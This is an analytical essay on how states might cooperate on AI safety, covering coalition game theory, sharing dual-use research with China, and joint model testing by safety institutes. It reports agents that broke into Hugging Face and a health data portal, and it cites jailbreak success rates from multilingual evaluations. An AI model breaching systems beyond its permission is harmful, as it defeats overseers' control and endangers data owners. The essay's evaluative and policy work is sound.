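In Barrett's model, each state first decides whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then decide together whether to act, based on what is best for them as a group. The outsiders decide separately, and none of them acts, since acting would cost 5 and return only 2. So each of k signatories gains kb − c if they all act, and nothing if they don't. Two signatories would each lose 1 by acting (2 × 2 − 5 = −1), so they do nothing. Three would each gain 1 (3 × 2 − 5 = 1), so they act, and the other seventeen states receive 6 each at no cost.

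Such an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The group of three passes this test. If one member left, the other two would stop acting, and the leaver's gain would fall from 1 to 0. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the same test outside environmental policy, to countries deciding whether to control a disease together.

A fourth member would leave. Four signatories would gain 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 each, but any one of them could walk out knowing that the remaining three would still act. It would then receive 6 instead of 3. An outsider thinking of becoming the fourth member compares the same two numbers and stays away. The stable number of signatories is therefore the smallest whole number k for which kb is at least c. (Barrett requires kb to be strictly greater than c, which makes a difference only when c is an exact multiple of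 b.)

The twenty states gain 105 in total, compared with 700 if all had acted. Inviting more states would not enlarge the coalition, because the rule does not depend on the number of states. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) use the same cost and benefit in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* and find that three states would sign whether the world had three states or two hundred.

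Large agreements can be stable when acting is expensive, but then there is little to gain from them. In the table, N stays at 20 and b at 2, and only the cost changes.

| Cost of acting | Stable number of signatories | Gain per signatory | Gain per outsider | Gain per state if all act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 35 |
| 19 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 39 | 20 | 1 | No outsiders | 1 |

At a cost of 39, all twenty states stay in the agreement, because if any one left, the other nineteen would stop cooperating. But at that cost, full cooperation is hardly better than no agreement. Barrett concludes that states are least able to cooperate where they have most to gain from it.

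States deal with each other year after year, so they can threaten to punish anyone who cheats. Game theorists had already shown that such threats can support cooperation among any number of patient players, but Barrett argues that a threat works only if the others would want to carry it out. Suppose all twenty states act, and one then cheats for a year. To punish it, the other nineteen stop acting for a year while the cheat makes amends by acting alone, which gives the nineteen 2 each. If they forgive it at once, they get 35 each, so they will forgive it, and the cheat knows this beforehand. Among three states, forgiving would give the other two only 1 each, less than the 2 they get by punishing, so the threat is believable.

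Verification can expose a member that cheats on an AI agreement, but it gives an outsider no reason to join. Barrett gets the same small coalition even when he assumes that all signatories comply, because international law may oblige states to honour treaties they have signed, but it does not oblige them to sign.

The order in which states decide also matters. If they choose one after another, the first seventeen refuse and the last three sign, because no other states are left to do the work. This gives a government a reason to announce early that it will stay out, even if it would join as a last resort.

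Several small agreements on the same subject may achieve more than a single one. If three of the seventeen outsiders made a second agreement, they would each gain 6 × 2 − 5 = 7 instead of 6. But this result depends on the simple way benefits add up here. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model in which a second agreement makes a noticeable difference only when there are few states.

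In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation, but even three may fail to. This is encouraging for AI issues where only what the United States and China do matters, though the model assumes that neither state minds if the other gets ahead.

### When every state must comply

Weakest-link goods lead to a different problem, one of assurance. Suppose each of twenty states receives 10 if all of them comply and nothing otherwise, and complying costs 5. If the other nineteen comply, a state gains 5 by complying and 0 by refusing, so it has no reason to free ride. But if even one other state refuses, every state that complied loses 5. Universal compliance and universal refusal are therefore both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

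A state gains on average by complying if it believes the probability p that all the others will comply is more than one half, since 10p − 5 is then positive. A single partner only has to be more likely than not to comply, but nineteen partners who decide independently each have to be about 96.5% likely to comply, because 0.965¹⁹ is about 0.51. Large groups are therefore fragile here too, even though no state wants to exploit the others.

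Verification is much more useful in this case than against free riding, because a government that can see its partners complying can safely do what it already wanted to do. It also makes sense to leave out states that could not spoil the result, since each extra participant whose compliance matters is another possible point of failure. A limit on training the largest models, for example, could leave out a state with no large data centres and no way to rent them.

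### Wide membership or demanding commitments?

Governments can also attract more signatures by asking for less. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his co-authors reply that states may comply because the treaties require little change, just as orchestras that rehearse less may play as accurately as others because they choose easier music.

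They illustrate the point with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. If a treaty cuts these tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. With larger cuts, the profit from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so retaliation has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The Bletchley Declaration was shallow by this standard, so its long list of endorsers is little evidence of how many states would accept a limit on development.

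One remedy Downs and colleagues suggest is to admit only states that will seldom want to defect. The members can then set and enforce a higher standard, which may be worth more than the participation of the states left out. But they say they do not know whether governments have to choose between a demanding agreement and one with many members. Some later evidence supports such a tradeoff. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, by Bearce and Eldredge, found that the world trade regimes did less to promote trade between members as membership grew.

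The main reply, Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), begins with a later model by the same three authors. Suppose eleven states differ in how willing they are to cut pollution, and the members of an agreement set one limit for all by majority vote. If all eleven belong, they choose the limit that the sixth most willing state prefers. Excluding the six most reluctant states makes the agreement deeper, because the remaining five choose the stricter limit that the third prefers.

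Gilligan shows that this happens because all members must adopt the same policy. If each can accept a different obligation, a reluctant state can join on easy terms without weakening what the others have promised. The others then gain nothing by excluding it and lose whatever it would have contributed. He points out that many treaties already work this way, including the Kyoto Protocol, which set different emission limits for different countries.

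For AI, the trade-off should therefore be sharpest where every member must follow the same rule. The clearest case is a common testing standard. Another is a ban on models with a certain dangerous ability, since such a model would be as dangerous in a small country as in a large one. Other obligations can differ between members. Contributions to a research fund can vary with a state's wealth, and duties to report incidents can vary with the size of its AI industry. But if members share confidential results, each new member adds another place where those results can leak, even if it has few obligations.

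### Can payments and penalties bring in more states?

States that have already signed may be willing to pay others to join. In the example with a cost of 5, a fourth state's gain would fall from 6 to 3 if it joined, but its action would give each of the three existing signatories another 2. If they each paid it slightly more than 1, all four would be better off.

This bargain is weak because the states that pay have an incentive to leave. Each now gains a little less than 2 inside the agreement, but could still get 6 by leaving while the other three stay. Payments therefore enlarge the coalition only if something else keeps the original members from leaving.

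A benefit that only members enjoy is more reliable. If membership gave each state something worth more than 3, joining would always be better than staying out, and all twenty would sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists several such rewards that researchers have suggested, including a joint AI laboratory and a share in the benefits of the technology. In AI safety, however, a generous reward can defeat the purpose of the agreement. Access to advanced chips, for example, would attract many governments but also increase the number that could build dangerous systems.

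Members can also penalise outsiders. Suppose that each member imposes a trade penalty that costs every outsider 0.5 and costs the members nothing. Before penalties, a state gains 3 by staying out, because it avoids the cost of 5 but loses the benefit of 2 from its own action. With fewer than six members, the penalties total less than 3, so outsiders still do better by staying out. With six, the penalties cancel the gain. With seven or more, joining is the better choice, and each new member adds to the penalty on the remaining outsiders until all twenty states have joined.

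William Nordhaus, an American economist, used this principle to propose a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumed non-members would have agreed in advance not to retaliate, a promise they would have no reason to keep. When Barrett and Dannenberg allow for retaliation, penalties sometimes achieve nothing, and at best they create two stable outcomes, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does.

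Groups of people then played this game in a laboratory. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to make trade depend on supplying the public good. In the other, this link took effect only if votes for it passed the tipping point. Groups in the second version tried the link less often but were more likely to cooperate when they did, and they earned more overall. This is an argument for giving an AI agreement a clause that delays both its duties and its penalties until enough states have ratified.

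The Venice scientists suggested making access to markets conditional on compliance with global safety standards. Control over chips could put more pressure on states to comply, but it is least effective against China, the state that most needs persuading, because China makes some of its own chips and could restrict mineral exports in return.

An agreement can also gain members without achieving much more. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds world markets for fuel and consumer goods to the standard model and finds that stable agreements can then have many more than the usual three members. These larger agreements do not cut emissions by correspondingly more.

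### Unequal states, rivals and companies

The states in these models are all alike, which Barrett acknowledges is untrue of real ones. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) tested whether differences between states make cooperation easier, since the states that care most could take the lead. In a model with two types of country, one of which suffers more from pollution than the other, the stable coalitions were no larger, and where any existed they were very small.

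States differ even more in AI, mainly in what they can do and less in how much they would suffer. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of an agreement. If every state except the United States signed a limit on AI development, the limit would still leave out most of the world's AI compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that no such agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China were parties.

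Barrett's model also omits rivalry. It assumes that each state cares only about its own gain, but governments that compete for military power also care about the gap between their gains. Suppose there are two states, and each one that acts bears a cost of 4 and gives both states a benefit of 3. If both act, each gains 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. If one stops while the other continues, the one that stopped gains 3 and the other loses 1, so cheating is worth an extra 1. If each government also subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own, cooperation is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to each, while cheating is worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Rivalry therefore raises the gain from cheating from 1 to 2.5, even though the costs and benefits of acting are the same.

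A limit on development can suffer from this problem even if an uncontrolled system would endanger everybody, because a government may believe it could win the race and survive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning. On this view, verification makes an agreement more stable if it prevents a defector from gaining a large lead before the others respond. An agreement would also be more stable if it reduced the risk of catastrophe more, since a state that broke it would give up more of its own safety.

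The models also treat each state as one decision-maker, but companies build most frontier AI. Chatham House lists the imbalance between governments and companies among the main obstacles to cooperation on AI. It also argues that Washington has no incentive to restrain an industry it hosts, and that lasting rules may come only after a crisis has made inaction more damaging. A government can sign an agreement and then find that it lacks the legal powers to make a developer comply, or that the developer has rented computing power abroad. Companies within one country can also free ride on each other. In some cases the necessary partner may be a firm, and its government's main task would be to make the firm's promise enforceable.

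### Four questions about any issue

A government cannot use the models to calculate exactly how many partners it needs, because nobody can measure the costs and benefits of AI safety precisely enough to assign values to b and c. The models are more useful for working out which states matter to an issue and why. A government can do this by asking four questions.

1. Who can supply the good? If one good effort is enough, a few capable states can do the work, and further members are worth having mainly for their money or skills. If efforts add up, the share of the total that the members control matters more than how many of them there are.

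2. Who can spoil it? Some states or companies could defeat the agreement by staying outside or breaking its rules. They have to take part, however unfriendly they are, unless the members can block them in some other way, such as by withholding chips.

3. What sensitive knowledge leaks to partners? A warning that an AI system has escaped control can leave out how the system works. Joint testing may reveal a model's weaknesses, and joint research may teach a partner to build a stronger one. The more damaging the leak, the stronger the case for a small group, even if other states have something to offer.

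4. Who must accept the result? A small group can write a testing standard, but the standard has little value if regulators in the main markets do not recognise it. These governments need a reason to trust the work, which might mean a chance to comment on it or repeat the tests. They do not all need access to the models.

China could undermine a limit on AI development, but it is also the country to which American officials would least like to reveal how their best models work. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need verification methods that show whether each side is complying while revealing little else.

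## Who should do safety research together?

Safety research seems the easiest issue on which to cooperate, because laboratories can copy published methods with almost no effort. A government that fears an accident in a foreign laboratory has a selfish reason to want that laboratory to use the best safety methods. But some of those methods are dual use, so the laboratory could also use them to build a stronger model.

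### Safety methods with a second use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. The training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a better product by teaching it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the method as a case in which safety and performance improve together. The method is also not tied to particular values. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, points out that developers can use it to make a model support freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

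RAND describes two less direct ways in which safety work can help a rival. The rival can use a test of how well a model assists with cyberattacks to train a model in that skill. Research into the inner workings of models, known as mechanistic interpretability, has also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Those designs helped developers with little computing power, such as Chinese companies under US export controls, without making the systems safer.

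American officials faced a simpler version of this choice in the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. These locks do not make a bomb more powerful, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Training with human feedback, however, changes the model itself, so a developer who learns the method makes its model both safer and more useful.

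The United States did not share the locks with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall danger. RAND sees the same problem in AI, where safety measures, like "seatbelts and brakes", may encourage a country to move faster. A more reliable Chinese model is more likely to be used in a weapon or a power grid, where its remaining faults could do more harm.

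RAND also blames a lack of earlier contact between experts for the failure to share the locks with Pakistan and China. It therefore advises the United States to start talking to Chinese specialists now, but to avoid technical matters. Safer topics include risk management, incident reporting and the "red lines" at which a model's abilities should cause alarm. The United States could learn from China on some of these, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

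When RAND published this advice in January 2025, China had no official counterpart to the American AI safety institute. The next month, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as such a counterpart (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Foreign researchers now have an obvious body to approach, although the association is a loose coalition and some of its members have direct ties to the government.

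### Which research is safest to share with a rival?

RAND's advice rules out most joint technical research. Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom work at RAND, divide the research into areas, look for four risks in each, and reach a more permissive conclusion.

- Joint work could advance the most capable models everywhere, including in ways that make them more dangerous.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the leading country, and so narrow the gap between them.
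- It could expose secrets about other technology. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess four areas of research proposed for cooperation, and judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluation.

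Research on verification develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking such a claim confirms something the owner has already stated, so it is unlikely to make any model more capable. Each side is also more likely to trust a tool it helped design. But designing checks that run inside a chip may require deep knowledge of the hardware, and an inspector in a data centre could learn how its security works. A partner might also build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

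Protocols are written procedures and definitions that the parties agree on, such as a company's plan for handling dangerous abilities or a common definition of an AI incident. Writing them mostly means recording what all parties already know, so it need not reveal secrets or give anyone access to a model. The main danger is that governments and companies will use the process to advance their own interests, as they often do with international standards.

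Cooperating on infrastructure, the shared computers and software that researchers use, is harder because the equipment has many uses. A partner could run a dangerous project on a computing cluster built for safety experiments, or tamper with the cluster. However, Bucknall and colleagues think a rival is less likely to gain a large secret advantage from a shared system, because the other users could more easily detect what it was doing. They worry less about general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which the network of AI safety institutes has already used in a pilot exercise.

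Evaluation is difficult for a different reason. Testers use techniques that bring out a model's hidden abilities, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Tests of cyber capabilities may also depend on secret information, and joint test exercises can give a partner access to the models. Testing for false or biased content and making test results more reliable both carry much less risk.

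Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on reasoning and historical examples, without doing experiments or measuring how much any rival had gained from past cooperation. They say their list of risks is incomplete, and they did not try to estimate the benefits of each area. Their ranking therefore can't show that verification is the best subject for joint research or that evaluation is a bad one. They also warn against concluding that governments should avoid the two harder areas.

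Their own examples suggest that the risk varies as much within an area as between areas. Joint work on a chip that reports its own use could reveal more than joint work on a test for bias, although verification is supposed to be the easier area. A government would do better to judge each project separately. It could also get some of the missing evidence by asking its own researchers to try to build a more capable model with the material it plans to share.

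A project also needs a subject that both sides care about. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. They found at least moderate agreement on every major type of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on some, including the need for users to know how a system works. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and Donald Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, an executive order.

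*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) is a more recent and less hopeful comparison. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese leaders worry less than American developers about AI as a threat to human existence, and more about political and social unrest. He sees common ground in the fear of cyberattacks and of systems that run out of control. But joint testing on cyberattacks could reveal some of the most sensitive information.

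### How much safety research crosses borders?

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University in Washington, publishes the broadest count of AI safety research by country. The figures below come from its *AI safety* and cover 2019 to 2024. An article counts for every country where at least one of its authors works.

| Country | Articles | Growth over the period | Share of all articles | Share of the most-cited articles |
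|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 4% |

Singapore is not among the ten countries that publish the most articles, but it has 3% of the most-cited ones. A government that chose research partners only by how many articles they publish would overlook it.

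These numbers are rough, though the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model picks out the articles using a very broad definition of safety, and that it makes some mistakes. The count omits unpublished work and articles that appeared only in Chinese. An earlier edition credited American authors with 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. The newer edition credits them with fewer articles for a later period, even though the field was growing, so the Observatory has probably changed how it identifies articles or authors.

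The number of frontier AI safety papers published in China each month has continued to rise, growing by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the Beijing research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

Most American safety researchers do not write with foreign co-authors. When they do, their co-authors are most often in China, which overtook Britain as their largest partner in 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, whose complete data end in 2022. Across AI research in general, American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 papers together in about a decade, more than any other two countries, The National reported in January 2025. They collaborate less in some fields. On bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers with American authors but only 13 collaborations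 between the United States and China.

Large totals can also make two countries look closer than they are. The United States and China publish so much that they would share many papers even if researchers chose partners at random. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) corrects for this by comparing collaboration and citation in about two million AI papers with randomised versions of the same data. On this measure the two countries have long been moving apart. Britain and Germany have grown closer only to the United States, developing countries only to China, and many other European countries to both. A safety research programme limited to American allies would therefore miss many countries whose researchers already work with China. Some European states could work with both sides.

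The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank, uses a different correction in ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. It defines the intensity of collaboration between countries A and B as

I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R_A × R_B),

where C is their joint output, weighted so that a paper counts for less if authors from other countries also took part, and R_A and R_B are the total research outputs of the two countries. If both countries double their research but write only as many papers together as before, the intensity halves.

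ASPI found that collaboration between the United States and China across 74 critical technologies peaked in 2019, and that its intensity has since fallen almost to the 2005 level. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 but only slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study, though they were still China's largest group of foreign partners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and describe a period of "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. Marina Zhang, who led that study, also puts the peak of joint US-China work at 2019. The two findings are not fully independent, because both teams took their papers from the Web of Science database.

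ASPI links the decline to American security policy, including the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that mainly prosecuted academics. Many researchers now avoid contact that is still legal. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, says people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

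An accidental dispute over sanctions can separate US and Chinese safety researchers even if neither government objects to their work, because they publish at the same conferences as other AI scientists. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, announced rules that would have excluded any institution under US sanctions. They withdrew the rules four days later, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology, which had called for a boycott, still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements.

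### Open to all, allies only, or in parallel?

Supporters of open research point out that unsafe models can harm people far from where they were built. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia is an American ally but has little control over how American companies train their models. It benefits from better safety methods wherever they are invented, as would any country exposed to a Chinese model.

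Openness may also produce better science. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that joint papers by Chinese and American researchers have more impact than papers the two countries produce separately. The strongest researchers may find foreign partners more easily, so this does not prove that collaboration improved the work. A better argument for openness is that outsiders can check published methods and find mistakes. Small groups seldom invite states without advanced AI, so these states have the most to gain from publication.

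Those who would share only with allies answer that a rival would use the results to catch up. Chinese scientists may well make the same discoveries independently, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. Distrust has also grown. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models from their outputs, and that Beijing called the accusation groundless. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that month that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its promises.

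These are good reasons to protect some research, especially tests that depend on military secrets, but not to withhold all of it. The Chinese companies allegedly learned from the outputs of commercial models, and keeping safety papers secret would not stop that. An allies-only policy also does little to improve Chinese models, which some American companies already use. Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published any safety test results with a release over the past year, according to The Korea Times. Some of the others may have tested their models without publishing the results, but foreign users cannot tell.

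In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He nevertheless recommends a narrow dialogue, combined with the strictest possible export controls. After the September summit, he said that talks could still help both governments understand the risks.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a middle course called "AI safety in parallel". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a binding agreement is probably impossible for now. Instead, each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange selected information about new threats and how to test for them. For example, they might discuss how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or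 evade human control. If the technical details were too dangerous to share, they could discuss their general approach.

Sheehan would share a technique if it did much more for safety than for capability. His example is one that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", which he thinks Americans would want even their adversaries to use. This principle is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can measure safety that precisely. RAND's point about seatbelts complicates it further. Suppose a technique makes a model 25% less likely to fail each time someone uses it in a dangerous setting. If its owner then uses it there a third more often, the expected number of failures stays the same, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Sharing the technique reduces the danger only if such use grows by less than a third.

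Sheehan's main suggestion, discussing tests for dangerous abilities, falls in an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. Discussing testing in general would be closer to their work on protocols and therefore safer, but each side would learn less. Sheehan accepts that working in parallel may not be enough if the technology develops badly.

For the United States and China, this middle course still has the strongest case because it does not depend on trust and lets each side learn whether the other understands the risks. Sheehan adds that the United States should walk away if China offers safety work only in return for looser chip controls, since half-hearted work done as a concession would not make models safer. On the Chinese side, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's rise. Keeping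 the exchange separate from trade would help with both problems.

The United States and China can publish results that do little to advance AI capabilities, work together on some verification tools, and run the most sensitive tests alone or with allies. A middle power has even more reason to treat these kinds of research differently, because it may need American models and Chinese co-authors at the same time.

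### Who pays for joint research?

The clearest example of joint public funding in 2026 is the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute. It funds research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. In February the British government awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and put the total fund at more than £27 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government planned to open a second round in the summer.

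The money comes from far fewer states than could benefit from the research. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia among the backers, along with charitable foundations and American companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. No American or Chinese government body appears on the list. This suits a best-shot good, since three willing governments can pay for a discovery that developers elsewhere may use. But the companies have a commercial interest in making their models more obedient, so the funders need to watch for projects that mainly improve products.

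British public funding for joint research with China, in all subjects, fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, according to ASPI. The Australian Research Council's funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Both countries could restore a small part of this funding for low-risk safety research without reopening cooperation in every sensitive field.

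Joint research agendas include many more countries, because writing one takes few resources and reveals few secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, has more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In 2025 a conference hosted by Singapore's government produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research with 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China. The signatories were individual researchers, so the list does not commit any government to pay for the work.

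Private foundations have sustained some of the ties between the US and China. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, describes twelve rounds of talks that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019 with funding from two foundations. The main product of the talks is a glossary of how each side uses AI terms in national security. A separate series of meetings between scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has produced joint statements on dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

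Such talks survived two changes of American president, perhaps because they needed no government money. That independence may also explain why they have had little effect on policy. According to the essay, the American researchers who take part seldom work with the people who advise Congress on AI. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, but their foreign colleagues cannot always tell whether they are giving their own views. Official talks have not yet made up for these limits. The experts whom VOA interviewed after the September summit expected the two governments to discuss incident warnings but not technological cooperation.

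## Who should test AI models together?

Governments can write a research agenda together without revealing secrets, but to test a model together they may have to share the model, the test questions and the results. Each of these can help someone build a stronger model or misuse an existing one, which is why Bucknall and colleagues put evaluation among the harder subjects for rivals to work on together.

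### What does a joint test require?

States can test a model together only if they have access to it. Any group of states can test an open-weight model, but developers have given very few governments early access to closed ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes agreements that let the institute test both companies' models before and after release, but these were not legally binding.

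*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a commentary from the think tank IAPS, suggests that companies gave the American and British governments access to their models largely because the companies operate in those countries and feel pressure from their governments. A company might also refuse to let one institute test a model if it knew that others would see the results. Each additional partner can therefore reduce what the group can test, and the commentary advises against giving the whole network early access.

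The testers also need a common test, but a test about weapons can itself be dangerous. Questions about making a pathogen more harmful reveal which steps their writers think matter most, and the marking guide contains the right answers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Canada's institute argues evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because a developer could train its next model on them.

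Adan and colleagues think institutes might share methods for national-security tests only if their governments already exchange intelligence. Of the network's ten members, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States most clearly qualify, since they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The results need similar protection. If a report that a model is good at a certain kind of cyberattack leaked, criminals would know which model to use, so a member with weak computer security can endanger all the others.

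A test in many languages needs more partners because machine translation is often too poor for the purpose, and someone has to know whether an answer would be legal, polite or useful in the country where people will read it. Few of the questions are secret. The work mainly requires skilled labour, which even a large group can run short of. A joint exercise in 2025 had 70 named contributors from nine members, but in an earlier one a single person reviewed all the answers in Telugu, a language of southern India.

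### From safety institutes to measurement

The network began with a statement that governments signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The statement called for institutes to work in compatible ways and reach a common understanding of AI safety, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that it set no specific goals. Germany and Italy signed it but now take part only through the European Union. Kenya, which was not in the original group, became a member in September 2024.

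The ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They adopted a mission statement and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content (Jackson, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, 2024). Some of that money was soon in doubt, because $3.8 million of the American contribution was to come through the US foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

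Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from these bodies' names. Britain's institute replaced it with "security". The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In December 2025 the network changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that Britain coordinates it.

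The narrower mandate probably helped keep the United States in the group. Members can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on how much of it to accept, and the Trump administration had little interest in discussing the second question with other governments.

In 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside organisations that test models. It explains how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. France's institute separately advised evaluators with little money to start with a quick test and continue only if the answer could change someone's decision. This advice is useful for smaller members, which cannot examine every new model.

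### What did the joint tests find?

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint test in November 2024, using an open model from Meta's Llama family. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the test as a proof of concept, meant to show how institutes in different countries could test the same model.

Singapore led the second exercise, which ran until February 2025 and involved every member except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.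 Another language model labelled each answer as acceptable or not, and people at the institutes then checked the labels.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. When Japan's institute ran the jailbreaking test itself, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A government relying on the English results would have badly underestimated the danger to users in its own country.

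The automated judge was unreliable in some languages. On 400 Japanese prompts covering privacy, crime and intellectual property, human reviewers rejected 111 answers from the two models, of which the judge had accepted 59. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. These figures suggest that small institutes hoping to save money with automated judges still need native speakers.

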